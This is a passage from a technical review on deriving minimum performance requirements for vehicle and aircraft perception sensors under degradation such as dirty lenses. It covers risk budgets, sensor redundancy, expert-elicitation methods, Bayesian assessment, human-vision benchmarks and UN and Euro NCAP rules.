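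In the fleet data, vehicles were stopping between lanes because the neighbouring lane was congested, so the developers made a narrower change. They limited how much faster the automated car could travel than the traffic beside it, choosing a limit that kept the total risk within budget. The paper doesn't give this limit or the resulting risk. The detectors stay the same, but they need a shorter detection distance in the situation where most of the harm arose.

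Engineers can use the same simulation to find a floor for a dirty camera. They shorten the camera's detection distances step by step, leave the other channels unchanged, and stop when the scenario's risk reaches its share of the budget. This sets a limit on the whole distribution of detection distances, which is more informative than a single cut-off but harder to write into a requirement.

### From a missed warning to a missed image

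Pai derives a limit for each camera image in the system that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs. The derivation starts from an earlier safety assessment, which rated a missing alert as minor. Aviation guidance allows failures in this category a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the components using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. After an adjustment for the average flight, which involves two signs, the sign detector may fail to confirm a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

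Stopping distance determines how long the detector has to reach that standard. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, with 3 s for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 m to stop. The system must work from 85 m away, so it has 19 m, or about 1.2 s, to collect its 12 images. It confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection and fails if 7 or more are misses. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

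P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are misses. At *p* = 0.124, the failure probability equals the allowed 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives 0.5 in 10,000. A detector that misses 1 image in 10 therefore seems good enough. If a dirty lens raised its miss rate to 1 in 3, it would fail to confirm a sign in 6.6% of operations, more than 300 times the allowance.

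The weak point is the independence assumption, which Pai acknowledges is false because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. The paper argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement if developers verify the system on realistic image sequences. But a per-image limit can't detect when misses cluster in a few approaches, as detector A's did in the previous section. A detector that misses every image on 10% of approaches and none on the rest meets the limit of 0.1 but fails in 1,000 of 10,000 operations, 500 times the allowed number.

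*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes such runs of errors by multiplying the probability of a first error by the probability of a second given the first, then of a third given the first two, and so on. If a detector misses 10% of images independently, the chance that it misses the next seven is 1 in 10 million. If each miss makes another 80% likely, the chance is about 1 in 38, even though the overall miss rate is still 10%. Dirt on a lens stays there from one image to the next, so it can easily cause such runs.

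Pai also assumes that the camera is working normally and leaves false alarms for later work. Leaving out false alarms makes the choice of six detections look easier than it is. Requiring only five would allow a miss rate of about 17% per image, but the system would confirm signs on weaker evidence. Setting a floor for a dirty lens requires the same calculation with realistic runs of misses and a limit on false alarms.

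### Dividing a crash budget among conditions

The calculations so far deal with one hazard at a time. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), that starts from all the crashes a perception component may cause. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe. ISCaP supplies the part that connects the whole vehicle's crash limit to the error rates engineers can test.

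It first divides the crash budget among hazards. Each hazard pairs a driving scenario, such as turning left across traffic, with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Part of the budget covers hazards nobody has listed. The paper suggests basing this part on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Those crashes involved human drivers, however, and an automated car may crash in other ways.

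For each hazard, the template multiplies the frequency of the scenario, the probability of the errors in that scenario, and the probability that the errors lead to a crash. It then splits the error probability by weather, light and other conditions that affect perception. The overall error rate is the average of the rates in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of encounters.

Suppose the accepted risk allows the camera to miss the stationary car in 1 of 1,000 encounters overall. With a clean lens it misses 1 in 5,000, and the lens is dirty in 2% of encounters. The limit for a dirty lens is then (0.001 − 0.98 × 0.0002) / 0.02 = 0.04, or 1 in 25. This limit is lax only because dirty lenses are rare, so a developer who divides a risk budget this way should also set a maximum error rate for every condition.

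The shares need as much care as the error rates. Salay and colleagues point out that weather varies by region and can be linked to the scenario. For instance, poor visibility from rain or snow is more likely when the road is slippery, so a yearly average would understate how often it occurs in slippery-road scenarios.

ISCaP connects errors over a whole encounter with errors in single images, and the connection can differ between conditions. Its left-turn example treats position errors caused by rain as independent from image to image, but not those caused by an oncoming car's reflective paint, because the paint is the same in every image. The template can therefore include the dependence that Pai's calculation omits, but developers still have to find the right formula for each condition. They can also work upwards from measured error rates to see which hazard or condition contributes most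 to the crash risk.

### Redundancy and shared causes of failure

An allowance of 1 failure in 2 million encounters is out of reach for any one of the three sensors, and Werling and colleagues estimate that proving it directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. Two-out-of-three voting makes the task easier because the system fails only when at least two channels miss the same obstacle. If the channels fail independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the system fails with probability

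P = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

The last term corrects for encounters in which all three channels miss, which the first three terms count three times. With miss rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, estimated from test counts, the combined failure rate is 1.1 in 100,000, about 22 times the limit of 1 in 2 million. Three equally good channels could meet the limit if each missed about 1 encounter in 2,450.

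The formula also gives a floor for one degraded sensor. If the camera's miss rate is *p*₁ and the other two sensors' rates stay at 2 and 3 in 1,000, the combined rate is about 0.000006 + 0.005 × *p*₁. If the system is allowed to fail in 2 of 100,000 encounters, the camera can miss up to 2.8 in 1,000. A camera completely blinded by dirt raises the combined rate to 5 in 1,000, because the system then fails whenever either of the other two sensors misses.

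Suppose, however, that fog blinds all three sensors once in 10,000 encounters. Fog then causes 10 failures in 100,000 encounters, and the separate misses bring the total to about 11, ten times the independent result. Better detectors would barely help, because even three that never failed in clear air would leave the 10 failures caused by fog. The car has to detect the fog and slow down or stop before it meets an obstacle.

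A shared cause can be dangerous even if it doesn't blind every sensor. Berk and colleagues model a majority vote among similar sensors whose errors are correlated. For rare errors, the model's correlation coefficient is roughly the probability that one sensor fails when another has failed. The table shows the model's results for three sensors that each miss 2 encounters in 1,000.

| Correlation | System failures per 100,000 encounters | Compared with independence |
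|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 54 | 45 times |

Testing one sensor at a time can't reveal this correlation, because each sensor's miss rate is the same in all three rows. The tests have to expose the sensors to the same encounters and record which sensors fail together.

Using different kinds of sensor reduces the correlation, and so does training their detectors on separate data, as the BMW example requires, but neither removes it. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background, which is the task in the blocked lane. They also recommend keeping a factor in the model if it has a weak effect on several sensors, because the combined effect on the system may be large. A thin film of road salt on every sensor cover could be such a factor.

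### The accepted risk

Each of these failure limits depends on an accepted rate of harm that the calculation can't supply. The BMW example bases this rate on human drivers, leaves the size of the safety factor open, and counts only crashes that the system causes. The accepted rate falls if developers restrict the system to conditions in which people seldom crash, because the human injury rate is lower there.

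Other criteria give different numbers. Minimum endogenous mortality, a principle from risk engineering, limits the risk of death that a new technology may add to a small fraction of the death rate in the age group least likely to die. Werling and colleagues calculate that one-twentieth of that rate, spread over 400 hours of driving a year, comes to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour. Human drivers in their example cause 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour, so this criterion is 2.5 times as lenient as requiring the system to match human drivers.

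The effect on the floor depends on how the sensors fail. For three equal and independent channels, a budget 2.5 times as large allows each channel about 1.6 times as many misses, because the system's failure rate grows with the square of each channel's miss rate. If a shared cause such as fog dominates, the allowance for that cause grows by a factor of 2.5.

Dividing the budget requires further choices. The BMW example gives the partly blocked lane 10⁻⁹ fatal collisions an hour, a tenth of the rate for human drivers, but no formula determines that fraction. In Pai's example, the missing alert counts as minor partly because pilots are still expected to look for the signs themselves. If nobody in the cockpit were looking, a missed sign would probably get a more severe rating, and the detector would have to meet a stricter floor.

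## Setting the floor by expert judgement

Developers can calculate a floor from an accepted risk or an assumed braking delay, but they first need a value for that risk or delay. When no measurement or regulation provides one, they have to ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this, in which each specialist gives numerical estimates and states how uncertain those estimates are.

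### The numbers that calculation leaves open

| Number | Example for the stationary car | Can later data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | Fatal collisions per hour allowed in this scenario | No, it is a choice |
| Safety margin | Metres added for worn tyres or slow brakes | Largely, on a test track |
| Tolerable error for the task | Position error at which the car still brakes in time | Yes, in simulation |
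| Range of a factor | The dirtiest lens likely before someone cleans it | Yes, by inspecting a fleet |
| Prior belief about the detector | Confidence, before testing, that it misses at most 1 car in 10,000 | Partly, over long operation |

In 2020, Willers and colleagues at Bosch wrote that the threshold at which a performance score shows a deep-learning system to be safe "cannot be obtained analytically in many cases". They called on the industry to collect its knowledge and set thresholds through standards.

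Later work has narrowed this claim but not overturned it. The BMW method derives failure limits, but from a chosen risk budget. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* describes how an automated-vehicle project divided the work. For a pedestrian crossing, safety engineers might name the probability of missing a pedestrian as the critical indicator. Nobody can measure that probability while the car is driving, so detector specialists propose substitutes, such as the detector's own uncertainty or the weather. The process produces interfaces for these indicators, but someone still has to decide what values are acceptable. Another 2026 study, on the sensitivity of vehicle perception, used a chosen confidence threshold of 0.75.

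### Asking a question that has an answer

Asking a panel for the shortest acceptable detection distance works poorly because the question mixes fact with preference. One expert may say 35 m and another 50 m because they disagree about wet roads or because one tolerates more collisions, and the facilitator can't tell which. In structured procedures, the facilitator therefore asks the experts only about facts, and whoever is accountable for the risk decides separately how much of it to accept.

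Suppose the developers require the camera channel to report the stationary car in time in 99 of 100 approaches. They can then ask: "At 17 m/s on a wet motorway, with worn but legal tyres, what detection distance would let the approaching car stop in time in 99 of 100 approaches?" Track tests could eventually provide the answer.

Each expert gives a low, a best and a high value. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) shows how to define these. The researchers told their experts that they would treat the low and high values as the ends of a 90% interval and the best value as the median. Each expert therefore sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The best value needn't be midway between the two.

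It may be better still to ask experts about the inputs and calculate the distance from them. If an expert thinks a wet road could limit deceleration to 3 m/s², the calculated distance is 58 m, with the same delay and margin as before. Colleagues can debate the deceleration estimate more easily than the distance.

### Four procedures

Delphi is the simplest method. The experts answer separately, and a facilitator sends them all a summary of the answers and asks them to answer again. After one or more further rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers mathematically. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for health-economic modellers, contrasts this with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). SHELF also begins with private judgements, but the experts then discuss why these differ and work towards one distribution for the whole group.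 The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which they can agree on without giving up their own opinions.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the discussion but doesn't aim for agreement. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe its steps:

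1. The experts study the question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest.
2. The facilitator rescales all the intervals to the same confidence, so that people can compare them, and shows the group the anonymous results.
3. The experts discuss the evidence and any different readings of the question.
4. Each expert privately gives a second, final estimate.
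5. The facilitator averages the estimates.

If an expert gives a lower bound of 36 m, a best guess of 45 m and an upper bound of 54 m, and is 60% confident that the true value lies in that range, the facilitator multiplies each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/60. The resulting 80% interval runs from 33 m to 57 m.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts before combining their answers. Besides the real question, the experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For the stationary car, these could be stopping distances from earlier track tests. Each expert receives a calibration score, which measures how well their stated probabilities match the true answers, and an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives zero weight to anyone whose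 calibration score falls below a cut-off.

### Five experts and their floors

A fictional panel answers the wet-motorway question and ten seed questions. The "seed results" column shows how many true answers fell below each expert's low value, between low and best, between best and high, and above high.

| Expert | Low | Best | High | Seed results | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
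| A | 38 m | 45 m | 55 m | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 40% |
| B | 31 m | 34 m | 38 m | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 36 m | 48 m | 66 m | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 35% |
| D | 42 m | 50 m | 60 m | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.1 | 25% |
| E | 30 m | 36 m | 42 m | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0 |

A perfectly calibrated expert would on average have 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the ten true answers in the four bands. The analyst measures the departure from these expected counts with

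*T* = 2 Σ *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

where *n* is the actual count in a band and *e* the expected count. An empty band adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Six of the ten true answers fell outside B's intervals, which should have missed only about one. This gives *T* = 15.0 and a score of 0.002.

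The example uses a cut-off of 0.05, which excludes B and E. In the full procedure, the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution its best score on the seed questions.

To combine the answers, the analyst turns each expert's three values into a probability distribution. For expert A, the analyst spreads 45% of the probability evenly between 38 and 45 m and another 45% evenly between 45 and 55 m. The remaining 10% goes into the two tails, which extend a little beyond the lowest and highest values anyone on the panel gave. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

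| Method | Median | Distance with a 95% chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 42 m | 62 m |
| Performance weights | 47 m | 64 m |
| Plain average of the best and high answers | 43 m | 52 m (claimed) |

The median would make a poor floor, since the panel sees an even chance that the car needs more road than that. A cautious developer would use the 95% value. The 95% reflects the panel's uncertainty and is separate from the "99 of 100 approaches" in the question, which describes variation on the road.

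At the 95% level, weighting hardly changes the floor. Most of the probability beyond 60 m comes from expert C in both pools, because C gave the widest range. Weighting matters more if the floor is set at the median. A camera that detects the stationary car from 45 m through a dirty lens would meet the equal-weight floor of 42 m but not the performance-weighted floor of 47 m.

The largest error comes from averaging the experts' high values, which gives 52 m. Under the equal-weight pool, there is only a 79% chance that this distance is enough. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi illustrate the problem in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) with two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives an interval of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and lies outside both experts' intervals. This removes the experts' disagreement,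 which was the best evidence of how uncertain the answer is.

B and E may have misread the question rather than judged braking badly. Their answers are close to the 30 m that the formula gave for a dry road. Discussion can catch this kind of mistake. One participant in Hemming and colleagues' study estimated the density of starfish on a reef at 60, then realised during the discussion that this was far too high and changed it to 0.6, much closer to the true density of 0.14.

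The calibration score can also mislead when the seed questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the score treats seeds as independent, although they often share a cause. If all ten came from one unusually slippery test day, a well-calibrated expert could get most of them wrong for that reason alone. If the ten seeds carry only as much information as five independent ones, a first correction halves *T*, which raises B's score to 0.06 and E's to 0.10, so both would pass the cut-off. In Calleo's simulations, the uncorrected score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts in a test meant to reject 5%. Using seeds from different roads, vehicles and days would reduce the problem, but adding more from the same test day may barely help.

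### How good the judgements are

Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish numbers, and later checked 13 of the predictions. Participants' 80% intervals typically contained the true value 69% of the time. Small groups' intervals also contained it 69% of the time at first, and 77% after discussion and a second round. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering again.

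The groups' best guesses were also more accurate than the typical individual's. After the second round, six of the eight groups did better than three-quarters of the participants. But combining the guesses of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than using groups of five to nine. A developer could therefore run a useful panel without finding dozens of specialists.

Choosing those specialists by reputation seems to work poorly. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and other participants had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated people. This supports using seed questions, which test judgement directly.

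The best evidence for weighting comes from Cooke and colleagues, who analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, but the average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Narrower distributions can be a risk when setting a safety floor, because one that is too narrow puts its 95% value too close to the car.

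Their results on point predictions suggest that asking experts for the whole range matters more than weighting them by performance. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of an equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of a performance-weighted pool. Equal weighting, which needs no seed questions, therefore gave most of the improvement.

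*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons judged Cooke's method by its own scoring formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Testing on separate questions fixes the reuse of seed questions but not the reliance on Cooke's formula. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) gives Cooke's method some indirect support, using a different score that is higher when a distribution gave more probability to the true value. On 45 older studies, the paper's own pooling method was almost certainly better on average than equal weights (probability 0.999), but not clearly better than Cooke's (0.66). However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly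 worse. Equal weights are probably a reasonable choice for a team that can't find good seed questions.

Nuclear safety provides the best-known engineering precedent. NUREG-1150, the US nuclear regulator's 1990 study of severe accidents at five power plants, used formal elicitation to obtain probability distributions from experts where experiments and analysis were insufficient. It shows that a regulator can build expert judgements into a major risk assessment, but severe accidents are too rare to provide much evidence of whether those judgements were accurate.

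Very few published studies compare expert-elicited floors for perception with later outcomes. The studies that could check experts' answers were about reefs, food safety and other fields, and good calibration there may not carry over to judgements about a dirty camera. Within perception, Shahbeigi and colleagues used expert judgements that were only illustrative. A developer could help fill this gap by recording the panel's answers before the track tests and publishing both the answers and the test results. A few weeks of braking tests might be enough to check the panel's answers to the wet-motorway question.

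### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts can also supply a prior belief about the detector, which lets a team combine earlier evidence with new tests. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior distribution over possible miss rates, which few assessors could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few beliefs they can defend, and then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least support to the safety claim.

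Suppose the floor allows the camera to detect the stationary car too late in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters, and the company wants 95% confidence that the camera meets this limit. Based on the development process and earlier detectors, the assessor is 90% confident that the camera meets a stricter engineering target of 1 in 10,000. The assessor has no view on how the remaining 10% is spread across higher rates of late detection.

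The worst case puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, the poorest performance that still meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the camera fails the floor but is hardest to tell from one that passes. After *n* encounters without a late detection, the confidence that the camera meets the floor is at least

*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

where *a* is the prior confidence, *t* is the engineering target and *b* is the floor's limit. With *a* = 0.9, *t* = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.001, the confidence reaches 95% after 830 encounters. An assessor who began with 50% confidence would need 3,270. If the panel can't agree on a value between 50% and 90%, the developer should plan for the larger number.

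A single failure can reduce the guaranteed confidence from 95% to 17%. Suppose the camera detects the car too late in encounter 831. The calculation now also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, because a detector that almost never fails would make the observed failure almost impossible. If the assessor is sure that no such camera can have a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the worst case moves the 90% to that rate, where a failure this early would be very unlikely. The confidence returns to 95% after about 4,600 further encounters without a failure.

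Salako and Muhammad (2026) use the same method for a safety monitor in an automated car, although their paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, is mainly about missing detail in operating records. Their assessor also starts with 90% confidence and needs 95%, but the engineering target is about 1 error in 9 billion decisions. They recommend using formal elicitation to set the prior confidence and published benchmarks to set the lower limit. One such benchmark compared 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets and found persistent errors.

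The method is conservative only about the prior. The formula still assumes that encounters are independent. Salako and Muhammad show that when the assessor doubts this assumption, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a thousand encounters in one dry week are little evidence of how a camera will perform in winter, when it is covered in road salt.

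### Where panels go wrong

People tend to anchor their estimates on numbers they already know, and the present camera's detection distance is an obvious example. The facilitator should therefore give the experts the data on brakes and tyres but withhold the detector's results until they have submitted their answers. The reef researchers similarly included past data only if they were public and needed to clarify a question. People also anchor on their own first answers. In the second round, participants typically changed only 3 of their 13 best guesses, although 36 of the 44 people who changed any became more accurate overall. The briefing before the first round therefore deserves more time than it might seem to need.

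Overconfidence produces intervals that are too narrow, like B's. Earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues found that asking people to state their own confidence in an interval reduces overconfidence, and seed questions show how much remains. Asking for a single best number hides the problem entirely. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' point forecasts vary widely and that very large errors are common enough that the average may not stabilize as more forecasts are added.

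Pooling also fails when the experts share a mistake. Five engineers who learned braking on the same dry test track might all assume a deceleration of 7 m/s² and agree on about 30 m, when a wet road requires 46 m. Their agreement would look like strong evidence. Adding more people with the same background wouldn't correct the mistake, but adding a tyre specialist or an accident investigator might. Recruiting only through recommendations makes such specialists harder to find, since experts tend to name others like themselves.

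Commercial bias is harder to detect. A floor that is 10 m shorter could spare the manufacturer from fitting a second camera, and an expert whose employer benefits may unintentionally give a lower answer. Seed questions don't reveal this bias, because nobody gains from shading an answer that the analyst already knows. The company can reduce the risk by separating the people who set the floor from those whose product must meet it, and by requiring panel members to declare their interests. It also helps to use an independent facilitator and to publish each answer with its reasons but without a name, so that employers can't punish experts for inconvenient answers.

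Experts can also go wrong when asked whether pictures from a dirty camera are "good enough", because they can recognise a car behind a smear, while a neural network responds to patterns in the pixel values. Willers and colleagues warn that the causes of a network's failures are therefore not necessarily intuitive to humans. They make the same point about artificial test images, which can look realistic to a person but differ from real ones in ways that make the test results meaningless. The detector may miss the stationary car because of a smear that an expert barely notices, or detect it despite one that looks severe. Experts can judge how dirty lenses get and how much road a car needs to stop, but it takes an experiment to find the distance at which the detector can still detect a car through the dirt.

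## Taking the floor from human vision or existing rules

A developer may be able to take a performance floor from human vision or existing rules instead of calculating one or convening a panel. People recognise cars through rain and frosted glass, so researchers can measure how far an image can deteriorate before people fail, and require a trained model to tolerate as much. Regulators and rating bodies have also published requirements for cars and machines. Using these standards saves work, but the people who set them had their own purposes, and each standard leaves out some kinds of degradation.

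### Measuring how far an image has changed

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to a camera image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either. Hu and colleagues give people the same task as the model and find the point at which people start to get it wrong. This avoids asking experts whether a dirty image looks "good enough", the practice cautioned against in the previous section.

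This requires a common scale for frost, blur and other changes. Software settings don't provide one, because the same setting affects different images differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can hide it. The researchers therefore use two existing formulas that predict how people perceive image quality. One of them, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite if a change is invisible. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. VIF is 1 for an unchanged image, falls towards 0 as the image gets worse, and rises above 1 if the change improves it. The visual change is then

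Δ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a car has a Δ of 0.507 when brightened and 0.985 when badly blurred.

To choose realistic image changes, the researchers used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries and dropped those that a single altered image can't represent. This excluded everything that happens over time, so the method can't cover lost images. They arrived at eight changes that software can apply at any strength.

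### Finding the limit people tolerate

The researchers recruited about 2,000 people online. Each participant saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. With 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of the eight changes, this produced 80,000 answers. The researchers then found the limit for each change in four steps:

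1. Calculate Δ for every pair and sort the pairs into equal intervals of Δ.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers in each interval, and smooth the results to reduce random variation.
3. Compare each share with the share of correct answers on the original images.
4. Set the limit where a statistical test first finds that accuracy has dropped.

They found a second limit by checking whether people gave the same answer, right or wrong, to an altered image as to the original. The limit is the level of alteration at which answers start to change significantly more often than they do for the least altered 5% of images.

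| Change | Limit for staying correct (Δ) | Limit for keeping the same answer (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People coped with blur until only 2% of the original information remained, as measured by the formula. Some of the limits are less exact than they look. For example, the paper's table gives the brightness limit as 0.87, but its text gives 0.80 and 0.86.

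### Two requirements and 13 classifiers

"Correctness-preservation" requires the model to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the first limit as on the originals. "Prediction-preservation" requires the model, up to the second limit, to keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered images. A developer could check prediction-preservation on unlabelled road recordings, because it needs no correct labels.

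A model can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. Of seven classifiers tested under JPEG compression, one ranked second for staying correct but last for keeping the same answer. In a vehicle, a detector with this weakness might find a stationary car in one image and miss it in the next.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The six trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. The seven trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry pictures, lost up to 8 points. The researchers weren't surprised, because nobody had trained these models on such a wide range of changes.

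The test was also very hard to pass. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the noisy ones, a loss of 0.45 points. To pass, the loss plus 1.645 times its standard deviation of 0.61 points had to be zero or less. With that much scatter, ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy images. Larger test batches would reduce the scatter, but the comparison would still favour people, because the method assumes they are unaffected unless a test detects a loss, while it assumes the model is affected unless a test rules one out. It would be fairer to allow both the same small loss, such as one percentage point.

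These results describe older classifiers. A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to 14 kinds of change and to the whole range from an untouched image to one with no visible information left. It found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier benchmarks had shown. It also found that some changes affect people in similar ways, so a developer could need fewer human tests.

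Both studies concern image classification. Hu and colleagues left object detection for future work, and published applications to detectors seem to be rare. They suggest measuring a detector's accuracy by average precision, but that would bring back the problem of counting near and distant misses alike. A developer could instead show people dirty-lens recordings of a car approaching an obstacle and note the distance at which they first recognise the obstacle, which would give a human limit in metres.

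### Where human vision is a poor guide

The requirement for correct answers compares a model's performance on altered images only with its own performance on the originals. In one of the paper's illustrations, ResNet50 passes even though it recognises the car in only one of three original photographs and a third of the brightened versions. A developer therefore also needs to set a minimum performance on clean images.

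People and a detector can also have the same average miss rate but make different mistakes. Suppose both miss 5 of 100 vehicles through a frosted lens. People might miss the five behind the thickest frost, while the detector misses five pale vans behind frost a person would hardly notice. The detector would then need a floor for pale vans, even though the human results give no reason to set one.

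A human limit may also be too lax for a fast vehicle. If fog prevents both people and the camera from recognising a stationary car until it is 25 m away, the camera matches human vision. But at 17 m/s the car needs 30 m to stop on a dry road, so it would crash, as would a human driver at that speed. The camera should meet whichever is stricter, the human limit or the stopping distance.

Lens dirt raises a more basic problem, because a driver doesn't look at the road through the camera's lens. If mud completely hides the stationary car from the camera, people who see only the camera's image will miss it too, so the miss doesn't count as a failure under the human limit, even though a driver looking through a clean windscreen would have seen the car. For dirt, it would make more sense to compare the camera with a driver's view of the same road, which is a much stricter test.

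Δ also does not indicate whether dirt covers something important. For a camera with a 52° field of view, a 1.8 m wide car 30 m away takes up about 6% of the image's width. A spot of mud just large enough to hide the car would barely change Δ for the whole image.

The limits don't carry over from one image collection to another, either. People tolerated frost up to a Δ of 0.84 on ImageNet but only 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a developer would have to test people on images from the car's own camera. This needn't take long. People spent about 17 minutes in total viewing the altered images for each change, while the researchers estimate that labelling a typical training set takes about 167 hours.

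Lidar and radar have no comparable human benchmark, because people have neither sense. If a person failed to recognise a car in a plot of lidar points, that would be weak evidence about what a trained model should manage.

### Human drivers and detection range in UN rules

The United Nations has adopted a human standard for driving as a whole. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists as number 185. According to UN News (2026), an automated system must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

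None of these announced requirements sets a detection distance or an amount of rain or dirt. A manufacturer still has to work out how far away its camera must detect a stationary car and defend that distance in its safety case.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the responsible UN working party gives January 2027 in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Only the older one, from 1958, lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. A regulation under that agreement doesn't apply to members that object to it (United Nations, 2026).

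An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157, does contain a distance. It has been in force since 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, the kind of function in the BMW example. For a system with a top speed of 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 m. This happens to equal the stopping distance calculated earlier for 17 m/s on a wet road with a deceleration of 4 m/s², so it leaves some room for poor braking.

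The regulation also requires the system to detect weather that shortens its range and to compensate, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. But it doesn't specify how much rain or dirt the system must tolerate, and it gives no probability for the 46 m. The 46 m therefore can't serve as a complete floor for a dirty camera, although a developer who chose a shorter distance at that speed would have to explain why.

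### What Euro NCAP varies

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates new cars for safety. The ratings inform buyers but aren't legal requirements. Its tests cover driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking. In 2026 it added "robustness layers", which change one aspect of a standard test to see whether the car still performs well. The table shows some of the layers in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) that apply when a car approaches a stationary car.

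| Layer | Change | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Stationary car turned by −10° or +20° | Same or better than the standard test | Track test |
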